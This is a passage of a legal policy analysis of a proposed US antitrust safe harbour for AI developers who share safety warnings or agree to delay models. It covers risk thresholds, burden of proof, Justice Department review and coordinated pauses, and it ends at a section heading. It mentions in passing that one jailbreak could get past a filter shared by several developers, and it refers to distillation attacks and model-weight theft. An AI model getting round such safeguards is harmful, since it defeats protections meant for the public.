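SB 53's single-incident rule excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents. Suppose criminals use one model to break into 30 companies over a year and steal $40 million from each. The thefts total $1.2 billion, but if they count as separate incidents, none reaches the $1 billion threshold. The combined harm could have counted under the Great American AI Act draft. Repeated attacks also give competitors a good reason to share information.

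The hazards in SB 53 are all things that a model does, so theft of a model's weights does not qualify unless the stolen model is then likely enough to cause one of the listed disasters. Borrowing this threshold would therefore mostly exclude copying by foreign competitors, which the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill put first in their announcement.

The definition is also limited to frontier models. A small model trained on genetic data could be dangerous even if it took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, accounted for this by setting a limit a thousand times lower, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. If Congress borrowed SB 53's definition unchanged, the safe harbour would not protect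 two companies worried about such a model.

The EU definition has the opposite problem. A risk can count as systemic partly because of a model's reach, so the companies with the most customers would find it easiest to justify cooperating, and their cooperation worries antitrust enforcers most. Including fundamental rights would also bring in discrimination and much else that the Schiff–Banks bill leaves out. The Code's category of serious incidents would be a poor substitute because it includes a single death from a faulty medical chatbot, which is a sensible reason to tell a regulator but not to relax antitrust law.

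### Four tests for a threshold

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, proposed that a threshold should track the risk the policy is meant to address, be hard to circumvent, be clear to the companies it affects, and stay accurate as technology changes. They were writing about which AI models a regulation should cover, so their criteria need some adjustment to apply to an antitrust defence. They also argued that different AI policies need different inclusion criteria, which is a reason to be wary of copying thresholds from AI safety laws.

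The casualty figure tracks risk well in one respect, because it refers directly to the harm that legislators fear, whereas computing power is only a rough sign of what a model can do. But a direct measure of risk is harder to apply, since nobody can observe the deaths at the time of the call. *Legal Considerations* makes the same point about definitions generally, saying that capabilities are harder to measure than computing power and that risk is harder still. The loss-of-control trigger tracks the eventual harm less closely, but the developer can see whether it has been met.

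A safe harbour with a casualty threshold would give developers a reason to overstate risk. A developer that might estimate 40 casualties to avoid a safety duty could estimate 60 to gain antitrust protection. Using a single definition for both laws would help, because a company that had told New York that its model posed no catastrophic risk would struggle to tell a court that it had cooperated with competitors because of such a risk. New York also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

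That discipline would also deter some honest developers from warning competitors. In the sandbox example, the developer might believe that its agent posed no catastrophic risk but that its competitors should still know about the flaw. Under a shared definition, calling them could look like an admission that its published assessment was wrong.

"More than 50" is precise, although the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act changes it to "50+". But none of the American texts gives a number for the probability words next to it, "foreseeable and material". Since the definition already fixes the size of the harm, "material" presumably refers mostly to how likely it is. A drafter who borrowed SB 53's wording would therefore still have to settle how likely the harm must be.

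Another test in the FRONTIER Act would be even harder for companies to apply. Licensed auditors must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. An auditor with access to a developer's confidential records might be able to do this over several months, but two researchers could not do it when they need to decide the same day whether they may talk.

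As for flexibility, the casualty figure should remain suitable over time. Fifty-one deaths will be as serious in 2036 as they are now, while a limit on computing power can become obsolete within a few years. American export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, and *Legal Considerations* describes how ordinary computers soon caught up. The government repeatedly raised the limit, and eventually the measure itself became useless. Inflation will slowly reduce the real value of the dollar figure. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $744 million in today's money. This gradually expands the duties under a safety law and would gradually expand the protection under a safe harbour. Linking the figure to inflation would prevent both.

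The casualty figure is flexible but not very clear, because applying it requires a forecast. FRONTIER's harmless-incident triggers are easier to apply but can't protect a warning made before the incident. Neither would work well as the only definition of a covered risk.

### Who could change the figure?

Mostly, only legislatures can change the severity figures in these laws. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise, but not lower, the limits on computing power, revenue and spending. The official could not change the figures of 50 people or $1 billion. New York's law gives rulemaking authority to a new office in its financial services department, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). A regulation generally cannot override a definition in a statute, so the office could probably clarify what counts as a serious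 injury but could not lower the threshold from 50 people to 20. From 2028 it must publish annual reports, which may recommend changes to the law. The European Commission can amend the computing threshold at which it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

The Schiff–Banks bill gives no official the power to interpret or revise its definition. If the Justice Department published its own view of what "substantial risk" means, courts would not have to accept it, because the Supreme Court ended mandatory deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). *Legal Considerations* concludes that Congress can still let an agency define a term if it says so explicitly.

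Even with that authority, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, which takes from several months to several years. Congress could shorten the process, or let the agency skip it in an emergency. Arnold and Bernardo expect objections to any such power: that changes will surprise companies, that the agency will extend the law too far, and that it will lack the necessary expertise. They suggest regularly scheduled reviews, access to experts, and a clause stating the law's purpose, to limit how far an update can go.

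In a safe harbour, customers and smaller competitors are the third parties who need protection from an overreaching official. Lowering the severity figure would exempt more cooperation from antitrust law, so Congress might require the Attorney General's consent. Raising it would withdraw protection from companies that were already working together. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to obligations that arise later. A similar rule in a safe harbour would give companies time to end or change a joint project, and would prevent a lawful exchange of warnings from becoming an antitrust violation after the fact.

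## Who decides that a risk qualifies, and on what proof?

Under the Schiff–Banks bill, developers would decide for themselves whether a risk qualifies. They would not need government permission to exchange information about it, but they would have to notify the Justice Department before an agreed delay. A court would review their decision only if somebody sued, perhaps years later. The sponsors point out in a one-page U.S. Senate summary that developers are the first to identify distillation attacks, which is a practical reason to let them act first.

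### From a phone call to a lawsuit

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model that seems to give working instructions for making a nerve agent. The developer's head of safety phones her counterpart at a rival. For two weeks they compare test questions and answers, then each company improves the filter that blocks such requests. A year later a business customer sues both companies, claiming they used the calls to coordinate their products.

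The customer must first prove an antitrust violation in the usual way. If the calls covered only filters, the claim may well fail at that point, and the companies will not need the bill's exemption. If the claim survives, each company can raise the exemption as an affirmative defence. Under the U.S. Senate text, a company must prove "by a preponderance of the evidence" that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of addressing a covered risk. A preponderance means more likely than not, so the company loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Each company must prove this about its own actions, so one could succeed and the other fail.

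The bill does not define good faith. Courts usually take the phrase to mean acting honestly, and sometimes also without intending to take unfair advantage.

A company with an affirmative defence can still be sued, and may spend years on the case even if it wins. Purpose is a question of fact, so a judge would rarely dismiss the case before the two sides had exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. The customer's lawyers could then read the safety teams' messages, and a remark such as "at least this slows them down a bit" would be hard to explain.

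The June version of the bill, a U.S. House of Representatives text, gave officials much more power over the defence. Companies would lose the exemption if the Attorney General or the FTC "determines" that they were not acting in good faith or were "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Companies acting in good faith could therefore have lost their protection because an official considered their conduct unreasonably anticompetitive. Under the July bill, a court decides whether companies have proved their defence, which gives them more certainty but leaves enforcers less room to correct a mistake.

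### What "exclusive purpose" allows

Under the bill, a company still acts for an exclusive purpose if "not more than an insubstantial part of the relevant action" serves other purposes. The bill does not set a percentage for "insubstantial".

Under US tax law, charities must operate "exclusively" for charitable or similar purposes, though Treasury regulations tolerate an insubstantial amount of other activity. In *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), a group claimed a tax exemption because it educated the public about fraud. The Supreme Court found that the group also wanted to promote a profitable business community, and ruled that one substantial non-educational purpose destroys the exemption, however important the educational purposes are. A court that applied this reasoning to a safe harbour would not let a developer excuse a substantial commercial purpose by pointing to a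 larger safety purpose.

That reasoning would defeat the bill's purpose if taken too far. A developer that stops a Chinese laboratory from copying its model also protects its own revenue, and the sponsors plainly want developers to cooperate against such copying. A court would have to distinguish a company's purpose from a benefit it merely expects. It might ask whether each step makes sense as a response to the danger. That test would allow developers to compare the attackers' account details, but not notes on which ordinary customers might switch supplier.

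Much also depends on what counts as the "relevant action". If two researchers discuss launch dates for ten minutes, that is about 17% of a one-hour call but less than 0.1% of a 200-hour joint project. Time is also a poor measure because a competitor can learn a launch date in one sentence. The 2015 cybersecurity Act avoids this difficulty by never permitting exchanges about "future competitive planning". The bill has a similar list of exclusions from information sharing, such as price fixing, boycotts and exchanges of cost information, but it omits competitive planning.

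Under the June version, exclusivity depended on how companies used the information, but under the July bill it depends on the action itself. The change helps a developer that honestly warns a competitor, because under the June wording the competitor's later misuse of the warning might have counted against both companies.

### Internal controls and the injunction

A company that receives information must use it to address a covered risk. It must also have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses of the information. Only the recipient loses the exemption if it breaks these conditions, but in most conversations both sides receive information.

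The bill does not specify the controls. A company might restrict who can see the information, keep it away from product and pricing staff, and record each exchange. Mondaq advises companies to define any safety collaboration narrowly, keep making their own commercial decisions, and check whether the arrangement excludes anyone. Keeping the information away from product staff would be harder for a start-up than for Google, because the researcher who receives it may also be planning the next model and cannot forget it. The company might also receive an unexpected warning before it has any controls in place.

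Even if the companies prove their defence, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction to stop them. The Attorney General must show that the companies' conduct would otherwise violate antitrust law and is "reasonably likely" to increase covered risks overall. Collaboration might increase risk if, for example, two developers in good faith pooled descriptions of unrepaired flaws in a badly secured database, where thieves could find them all. It might also do so if several developers adopted the same filter, because a single jailbreak could then get past it on all their systems.

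This test counts only covered risks, so an increase in fraud would be irrelevant. The court would also have to add up very different dangers. If a joint project made a biological attack less likely but the theft of a model more likely, the bill would give the judge no method for comparing them. An injunction would stop future conduct but would not require the companies to pay damages for what they had already done in good faith.

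### Does the danger have to be real?

Suppose a chemist later establishes that the nerve agent instructions would never have worked. The bill does not specify whether the two companies would still have a defence. A court could require an actual risk, an honest belief in one, or a reasonable belief in one.

The customer would argue that the exemption requires an actual risk. It covers information "relating to a covered artificial intelligence security risk", and the bill defines that risk by what AI has the potential to do, not by what a developer thinks it can do. The 2015 Act expressly covers unusual activity that "appears to indicate" a security vulnerability, but the bill's sponsors did not copy those words.

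The companies would reply that the burden-of-proof clause mentions only good faith and exclusive purpose, both of which concern their state of mind. A company can act for the purpose of addressing a risk even if the risk turns out not to exist. The protected purposes also include "identifying" and "investigating" a covered risk, which would make little sense if the companies had to be right about the risk beforehand. This seems the better reading, but a careful lawyer would still have to take the other one into account.

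The word "potential" leaves this unsettled because it can describe either the model or the evidence. Suppose that at the time of the call, the test results implied a 30% chance that the instructions would work. If "potential" means that the model really could help make the weapon, the companies must prove that this was more likely than not, and 30% is not enough. If "potential" includes a possibility that nobody has yet ruled out, they need only prove that the 30% chance existed, which they can do with their test records.

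The bill requires "reasonable" controls but does not apply that word to the companies' beliefs, so an honest but unreasonable belief might be a defence. An executive might, for example, sincerely think that a rival's customer service chatbot was about to take over the power grid. In practice a court would probably doubt that such a belief was sincere. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), an airline pilot charged with tax crimes said he honestly believed that wages were not income. The Supreme Court held that an honest belief could clear him even if it was unreasonable, but added that a jury was less likely to accept an unreasonable one.

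Congress could remove most of this uncertainty with one sentence protecting companies that reasonably believed, on the evidence they had at the time, that a covered risk existed.

### Testing to find out

The question matters more for joint testing because developers often cannot know before a test whether a covered risk exists. If the exemption required an actual risk, they would need the test's result to know whether they could lawfully run it. Suppose one joint test in ten finds a real danger. The exemption would protect only that test, and a lawyer asked to approve the tests in advance could not tell which one it was.

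Developers can avoid some of the legal risk by testing only public models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but these tests can find a danger only after the public has access to the model.

The bill solves much of this problem, because "evaluating" and "testing" a covered risk are protected purposes. The definition also refers to the potential of "artificial intelligence" in general, not of a particular model. Two developers who test whether a model can help someone make a virus are therefore evaluating a danger that AI can pose, even if that model turns out to be harmless. Protected "assistance" includes software, hardware, data and personnel, so one developer could also lend the other an unreleased model, computing time or a few engineers.

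Open-ended testing is harder to fit into the bill. Suppose two companies exchange models for a week to see what goes wrong. They could say they are identifying covered risks, but they would probably also find biased answers and invented facts. If they plan to spend two of the five days on those problems, 40% of the work has another purpose, which is too much to call insubstantial. Their lawyers would want a written test plan limited to the bill's categories. That would strengthen the companies' defence, but it would make the testing worse because researchers would have less freedom to look for unexpected problems.

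The same wording also sets no obvious end point for an evaluation. A developer could claim for months to be still "evaluating" a rival's unreleased models while learning a great deal about the rival's plans. The main limits on this are good faith and exclusive purpose, and both depend on the companies' actual intent.

### Developers as judges in their own case

Critics object that the companies with the most to gain from cooperation would decide when it was justified. Singh, writing for the competition policy site ProMarket, raises a similar concern about Project Glasswing, a group Anthropic formed to find and repair software flaws with its Mythos model. She warns that the group could become a front for an illegal cartel and argues for regulatory oversight. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ* makes the general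 point that a collaboration can mask conduct that would otherwise be criminal.

This can happen even if the companies are honest. A developer that has spent heavily on safety may sincerely think a cheaper rival is reckless, and self-interest makes that easier to believe.

Just Security replies that the bill's safeguards work together, and that existing antitrust remedies still apply to conduct that goes beyond addressing a covered risk. On this view, developers initially decide whether a risk qualifies, but a court makes the final decision.

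That is a good answer to the claim that companies could declare themselves exempt, but it relies on somebody suing, and customers are unlikely to learn of a private call between two safety teams. The bill does not require companies to report an exchange of information, even afterwards. If a case did reach court, many of the people able to say whether the model had been dangerous would work for the developers. Under existing law, the companies' opinion of the danger matters much less, because a court mainly examines the effect on competition.

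Congress could make abuse easier to detect without delaying any warnings. It could require companies to write a short record at the time of each warning, stating what they had seen, which covered risk they suspected and who took part, and to send the Justice Department a confidential copy within 30 days. A company could still write a misleading record, but it would have to choose its explanation before it knew what a plaintiff would allege.

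### How long does the Justice Department take?

Developers could ask an official first instead of judging the risk themselves. The Justice Department already offers business reviews, in which its antitrust division tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Antitrust Division business review procedure* (2010), companies must describe the plan in writing and disclose all relevant data. The division considers only proposed conduct and can refuse a request.

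In *What Is A Business Review?*, the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division promises its "best effort" to answer questions about joint ventures and information exchanges within 60 to 90 days if the companies file certain documents at the start. For an information exchange, these include a sample of everything they plan to share. The division calls the time limits "targets, not deadlines".

Replies have generally taken three to six months and may now take longer because the division is short of staff, according to *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Open-weight models are perhaps four to seven months behind closed ones, so if a developer waited six months for permission to discuss a new hacking capability, anyone could be able to download a similar model by the time the answer arrived.

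The division can work faster in an emergency. The Department of Justice's *Business Reviews* lists expedited procedures for hurricanes and for COVID-19, and in 2020 the division aimed to answer pandemic requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Morrison Foerster counts nine letters that year. From 2009 to 2019, companies submitted fewer than five requests a year. An expedited procedure for AI seems feasible, though the division would need technical advice to judge whether a model was dangerous.

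A favourable letter gives limited protection. It covers only the companies that asked for it, states the division's intention only on the date it was issued, and does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. Felstead cites a ruling in *United States v. Grinnell Corporation* that a present intention not to act is not the same as future immunity. The reassurance is strongest for criminal cases. According to the regulation, the division had never prosecuted companies after stating that it did not intend to act, provided they had made full disclosure.

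Another problem is that the division puts the request and its reply in a public file, and normally adds the supporting information within 30 days. Companies can ask it to withhold material whose release would harm them, and a developer describing an unrepaired flaw would certainly need to ask.

Felstead suggests that developers may not have requested reviews because a refusal to answer would leave them more uncertain and more afraid of an investigation. Another, simpler reason is that the programme had been inactive since 2021, according to Morrison Foerster, and the division announced only on 8 July 2026 that it would restart it.

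Developers would get more from a review if they asked about a standing arrangement for exchanging warnings instead of a particular danger. They could describe who may call whom, what they may discuss and who keeps the record. Once they had an answer, they could exchange warnings under that arrangement without waiting for another review.

### Four alternatives

| Who decides, and how | Speed | Certainty for companies | Resistance to abuse |
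|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, on a reasonable belief that a court can review | Immediate | Moderate; honest mistakes are safe if the evidence supported them | Moderate; careless and far-fetched beliefs fail |
| Companies, with a rebuttable presumption in their favour | Immediate, once they have recorded the required evidence | High, unless a plaintiff has strong contrary evidence | Weaker; the plaintiff must disprove what the companies recorded |
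| An agency, by prior certification | Days in an emergency, otherwise months | High if the certificate binds courts; much lower for a business review letter | Strong, if the agency has the expertise |
| An agency, through a risk list updated by rule | Immediate for listed risks; months or years to add one | High about the kind of danger, lower about a particular finding | Moderate; developers may lobby to add risks |

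A reasonable-belief standard works well when experts disagree. Two safety teams can both be reasonable even if their estimates differ, so a court does not have to choose between them. The court only has to decide whether a competent researcher could have reached each team's view from the same evidence.

A rebuttable presumption makes the court assume that the companies qualify unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. Congress could grant it when a company has recorded a specific trigger, such as a failed safety test, before making the call. This would make weak lawsuits easier to end early. But the plaintiff would have to disprove the companies' account using evidence that the companies mostly hold.

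Congress has already combined these two methods for another group of competitors. Doctors on a hospital's review panel sometimes vote to restrict or remove a rival, who may then sue them under antitrust law. The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 protects the panel from damages if it reasonably believed it was furthering the quality of care, made a reasonable effort to obtain the facts and followed a fair procedure. The court presumes that the panel met these standards unless the doctor proves otherwise. The doctor normally gets notice and a hearing, but an AI developer's customers may never hear about the call. The presumption would therefore be riskier for AI, and Congress should limit it to technical exchanges for which the companies have sent the Justice Department a record.

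Prior certification resists abuse best, and the official findings under the Defense Production Act show how strict it can be. It is too slow for an urgent warning but could work for standing arrangements and for joint projects that companies plan months ahead. A binding certificate would need new legislation, since a business review letter cannot stop a private plaintiff from suing.

A list updated by rule would settle only which kinds of risk qualify. If an official added AI-assisted fraud to the list, for instance, developers would still have to judge whether what they saw was an example of it. Congress would therefore need a standard of belief even if it created such a list. For exchanges of information, the best choice is a reasonable belief, judged on the evidence available at the time, because it lets developers call immediately but does not protect exchanges about a danger they had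 no good reason to suspect.

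## Should an agreement to delay a model require a graver risk than an exchange of information?

A reasonable belief may justify a phone call, but the two developers in the nerve agent example might also want to agree that neither will release its next model for three months while they improve their filters. Comparing test questions harmed their customers little or not at all, but the delay would leave those customers with older models for three more months. The Schiff–Banks bill applies the same definition of risk to the exchange of information and the delay.

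### Why a joint pause is the hardest case

Felstead (2026) suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry. It is also the one most likely to cause antitrust trouble, because it looks like an output restriction.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that price fixing and output limits among competitors are "ordinarily condemned as a matter of law" under the per se rule, because they are so likely to harm competition. The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Court did not apply the per se rule, because teams cannot sell a contest unless they agree on some rules, such as the size of the field. It examined the television limit's effects instead, and still struck the limit down.

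That exception does little for AI developers, since any of them can build and sell a model without its competitors' agreement. Felstead also says that courts sometimes avoid the per se rule when they have little experience of an arrangement, which gives developers a better argument. No court is known to have ruled on a pause that follows a failed safety test. Even if this argument succeeded, developers would only get the fuller inquiry, where the 1978 engineers' case would still make it hard to defend the pause on safety grounds.

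The wording of an agreement also matters. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* points out that a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a joint investment in safety research that lets each company set its own timetable.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

*Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme that begins with tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model fails stops work on that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models. Work resumes after the developers have investigated the capability, added safeguards and met safety thresholds. Felstead explains how the antitrust risk differs between the scheme's four versions.

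Under voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing and stop only because of public pressure. This carries little legal risk because Section 1 applies only to agreements, but no developer can count on the others to pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no developer paused.

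Under a pausing agreement, developers contract with each other to have a third party test their models, to report failures to one another, and to pause until the thresholds are met. A court could easily treat this as a plain output restriction and hold it illegal per se.

In the third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. If developer A's model fails, the auditor tells developer B, which has promised the auditor that it will pause. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason. But A's failure would still keep B's product off the market, and separate dealings can amount to a common plan. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and demanded minimum ticket prices for later showings of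 their films. The Supreme Court upheld a finding that the distributors had conspired with each other.

Finally, a law or regulation could require the pause. Developers who obeyed it would not violate antitrust law, because they would be carrying out a legal duty and would not need an agreement.

A developer that wants its rivals to keep their word will ask for firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating. Felstead observes that a plaintiff would use these features to prove that an agreement existed.

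### What developers asked for in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic described something close to a pausing agreement. It said that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and it wanted several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. It also said that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

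Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement in July acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The employees asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September and proposed three steps, which Holland & Knight describes in detail. First, developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access to their systems. This requires no agreement between competitors, and Anthropic committed to it on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to development. For example, a model that could break into computer systems at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety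 checks before its developer trained it further or released it. Companies could also agree to limit computing power, training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. The third step would extend coordination to non-democratic governments.

Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. He also wrote that regulation would be the most effective way to slow development, because it would bind companies that refused to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes that passage and argues that both regulation and voluntary cooperation would protect Anthropic from newer competitors.

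It is unclear how large an exemption developers want. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said developers did not have to wait for an exemption to start giving the public confidence in their safety work.

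Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Their main evidence is that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. Huamani reports that the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

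The plaintiffs will need more than the endorsements. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Endorsing an essay does not amount to promising to delay a particular model. No ruling was known by early December 2026, but how quickly the lawsuit was filed shows why a company's lawyers would worry about even a public conversation.

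### How officials and critics replied

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Senator Josh Hawley rejected an exemption on 30 September and wants to make developers liable for harm caused by recklessly designed agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that President Trump dismissed the underlying fear as a hoax.

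Many who say existing law is sufficient are talking about conversations and technical work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver to let companies talk about safety, and several antitrust experts cited the agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats. Mondaq notes that the statement does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Jonathan Kanter, the former antitrust chief, supports legitimate safety collaboration but says that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". His support therefore gives little assurance to a company that wants to agree on a delay.

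In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its contributors how antitrust law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires a slower rollout. One of the two positions it offered them was that developers need no exemption, because existing law can recognise genuine and narrowly tailored cooperation. Felstead wants more protection for safety work but rejects a general exemption, calling instead for a narrow mechanism with conditions that exclude ordinary collusion.

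### What the bill requires for a delay

The U.S. Senate text lets companies agree to delay or otherwise limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. It defines risk the same way for these agreements as for exchanges of information. The main extra condition is that companies must notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing before the delay starts, describing the specific covered risk and the scope of the restriction.

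This condition is useful because a company that must name a specific danger cannot rely on a general sense that AI is moving too fast, and must commit to its reasons before anyone sues. If the Californian court did find that the companies made an agreement in September, the bill would not have protected them unless they had given notice beforehand.

But the Department does not have to approve the delay or reply to the notice. There is no waiting period, so companies could begin the delay the day they send the notice. The bill does not require them to attach evidence. It also sets no time limit, unlike the Defense Production Act and the pandemic law.

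The Department must keep the notice confidential and may use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Confidentiality is sensible if the notice describes an unrepaired flaw, but customers may never find out why a new model was delayed. If the companies prove their defence, the Attorney General can stop the delay only by showing that it is likely to increase AI risks overall. A pause that let a careless rival catch up might meet that test, but high costs to customers would not be enough on their own.

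The purpose of a delay must be "reducing" a covered risk, whereas companies may exchange information to identify or evaluate one. If two developers held back their models to test whether a danger existed, they would have to argue that waiting reduced the risk even if the tests found nothing. A court might well agree, but the sponsors could avoid the argument by protecting short delays for evaluation.

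The bill's list of forbidden conduct, which includes price fixing, market allocation and boycotts, applies to exchanges of information but not to delays. The sponsors may have feared that an agreed delay could look like a boycott and lose its protection if the list applied. But two developers worried about hackers could agree that one will offer its coding model only to banks and the other only to hospitals. This would limit the use of AI and also end competition between them. A court would probably doubt that safety was their exclusive purpose, but it could not point to an express ban on market allocation.

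The bill also does not limit its protection to agreements in which companies restrict their own models. Several large developers could try to use it to defend an agreement to withhold computing power from a start-up whose safety tests they distrusted.

### Should delays have a higher threshold?

An agreed delay usually harms customers more than an exchange of warnings does, so it should require a graver risk. To illustrate how much graver, suppose, as in an earlier example, that a model has a 0.1% chance of helping to cause 10,000 deaths. At $10 million per death, the harm would be $100 billion, and the expected harm is $100 million.

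| | Phone call | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to customers | $100,000 | $300 million |
| Reduction in the risk | 1% | 50% |
| Expected harm avoided | $1 million | $50 million |
| Probability at which benefit equals cost | 0.01% | 0.6% |

The call is worthwhile and the delay is not, even though the delay reduces the risk far more. The danger would have to be six times as likely to make the delay worthwhile, while the call would still be worthwhile if the danger were a tenth as likely.

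These harms can also outlast the delay, because other businesses build products on new models. Competitors who have agreed on one release date may find it easier to agree on the next. Developers are also more tempted to misuse an agreement to delay than an exchange of information, because a developer whose own model is behind schedule benefits from almost any pause, while warning a rival about a flaw brings little gain.

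A delay can even make people less safe. Anthropic warned in its June essay that everyone could be worse off if a slowdown lets the least cautious developers catch up. Telling other companies about a flaw seldom carries that risk, provided they keep the information secure.

The main argument against a higher threshold is that a delay may be most useful before developers know much about the danger. If they release a model's weights and then discover that the model can help someone make a nerve agent, they cannot recall the copies. A law that required strong evidence before a delay could prevent developers from using the delay to collect that evidence.

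Two standards would also be harder to apply. Researchers might begin a call by sharing findings about a flaw and end it by agreeing to delay a model for a week. The risk would have to meet the higher threshold for the agreement, but only the lower one for the exchange of findings. Companies could manage this by letting safety staff exchange findings while allowing only senior managers, with a lawyer present, to agree on a delay, but that would slow them down when they may need to act quickly.

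A one-week delay can be worthwhile at a probability of harm that does not justify three months. At the same rate of $300 million for three months, one week costs about $23 million. If a week of testing and repairs would also remove half the risk, it would avoid $50 million of expected harm. The law can reasonably allow a short delay on incomplete evidence, as long as the companies must have more evidence before they extend it.

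### Felstead's carve-out

Felstead would add protection for pauses to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already covers some joint research. The Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the agencies can also limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of products, so a joint pause probably does not qualify.

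He proposes a narrow exception for pauses that companies can show are linked to reducing a risk. They would have to agree on the pause through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process, in response to a specific trigger such as a new vulnerability or an emergent capability. He does not suggest a maximum length or say who would conduct the review.

This is much stricter than the Schiff–Banks bill about when companies may pause, and it also gives them less protection. They would escape the per se rule, but a court would still examine the pause's effect on competition. The Act tells courts to consider all relevant factors "affecting competition", which probably excludes public safety after the 1978 engineers' decision. Congress would therefore need to say expressly that courts may weigh the reduction in risk. Otherwise, a court could find a pause unlawful even if it met every condition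 of the exception.

### An illustrative two-tier rule

The rule and figures below are only examples of how Congress could combine a low threshold for warnings with a higher one for delays.

1. **Exchanging information or assistance.** Companies qualify if they reasonably believe, on the evidence they have at the time, that AI could cause a listed danger.
2. **Agreeing to a delay.** Companies qualify if they meet all of these conditions:
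   - A recorded test result, vulnerability or incident shows a credible route to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
   - The delay covers only their own models that may share the dangerous capability or flaw.
   - They notify the Justice Department beforehand, attach the evidence and state what would end the delay.
   - The delay ends after 14 days unless the Attorney General approves an extension of up to 90 days, based on tests that confirm the capability or flaw.
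   - They do not fix prices, divide markets or organise a boycott, and they do not start a second 14-day delay over the same finding.

The developers in the nerve agent example could call each other at once under the first tier. If they had recorded the model's answers, they could also hold back their models for 14 days while a chemist checked the instructions. If the chemist found that the instructions would work, they could ask for more time. If not, the delay would end, but they would still have a defence for the days they had waited.

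Fourteen days may be too short for a difficult investigation, and an Attorney General hostile to the developers could refuse every extension. Each company could still delay its own model after that, but it could not rely on an agreement that the other would do the same.

The rule would not protect the wider slowdown that Amodei proposed, because industry-wide limits on computing power do not depend on a particular test result. Developers who want such limits would need Congress or a regulator to impose them, as in Alaga and Schuett's fourth version. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, though in June he thought it the least likely in the near term.

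## How would the definitions sort real cases?

The nerve agent example was invented to fit the weapons category. Real cases fit less neatly, and six from 2025 and 2026 show which words in the Schiff–Banks bill would decide whether developers could cooperate. The bill is not yet law and no court has interpreted it, so the classifications below are readings of its text, and a judge could disagree with any of them.

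### Distillation by Chinese companies

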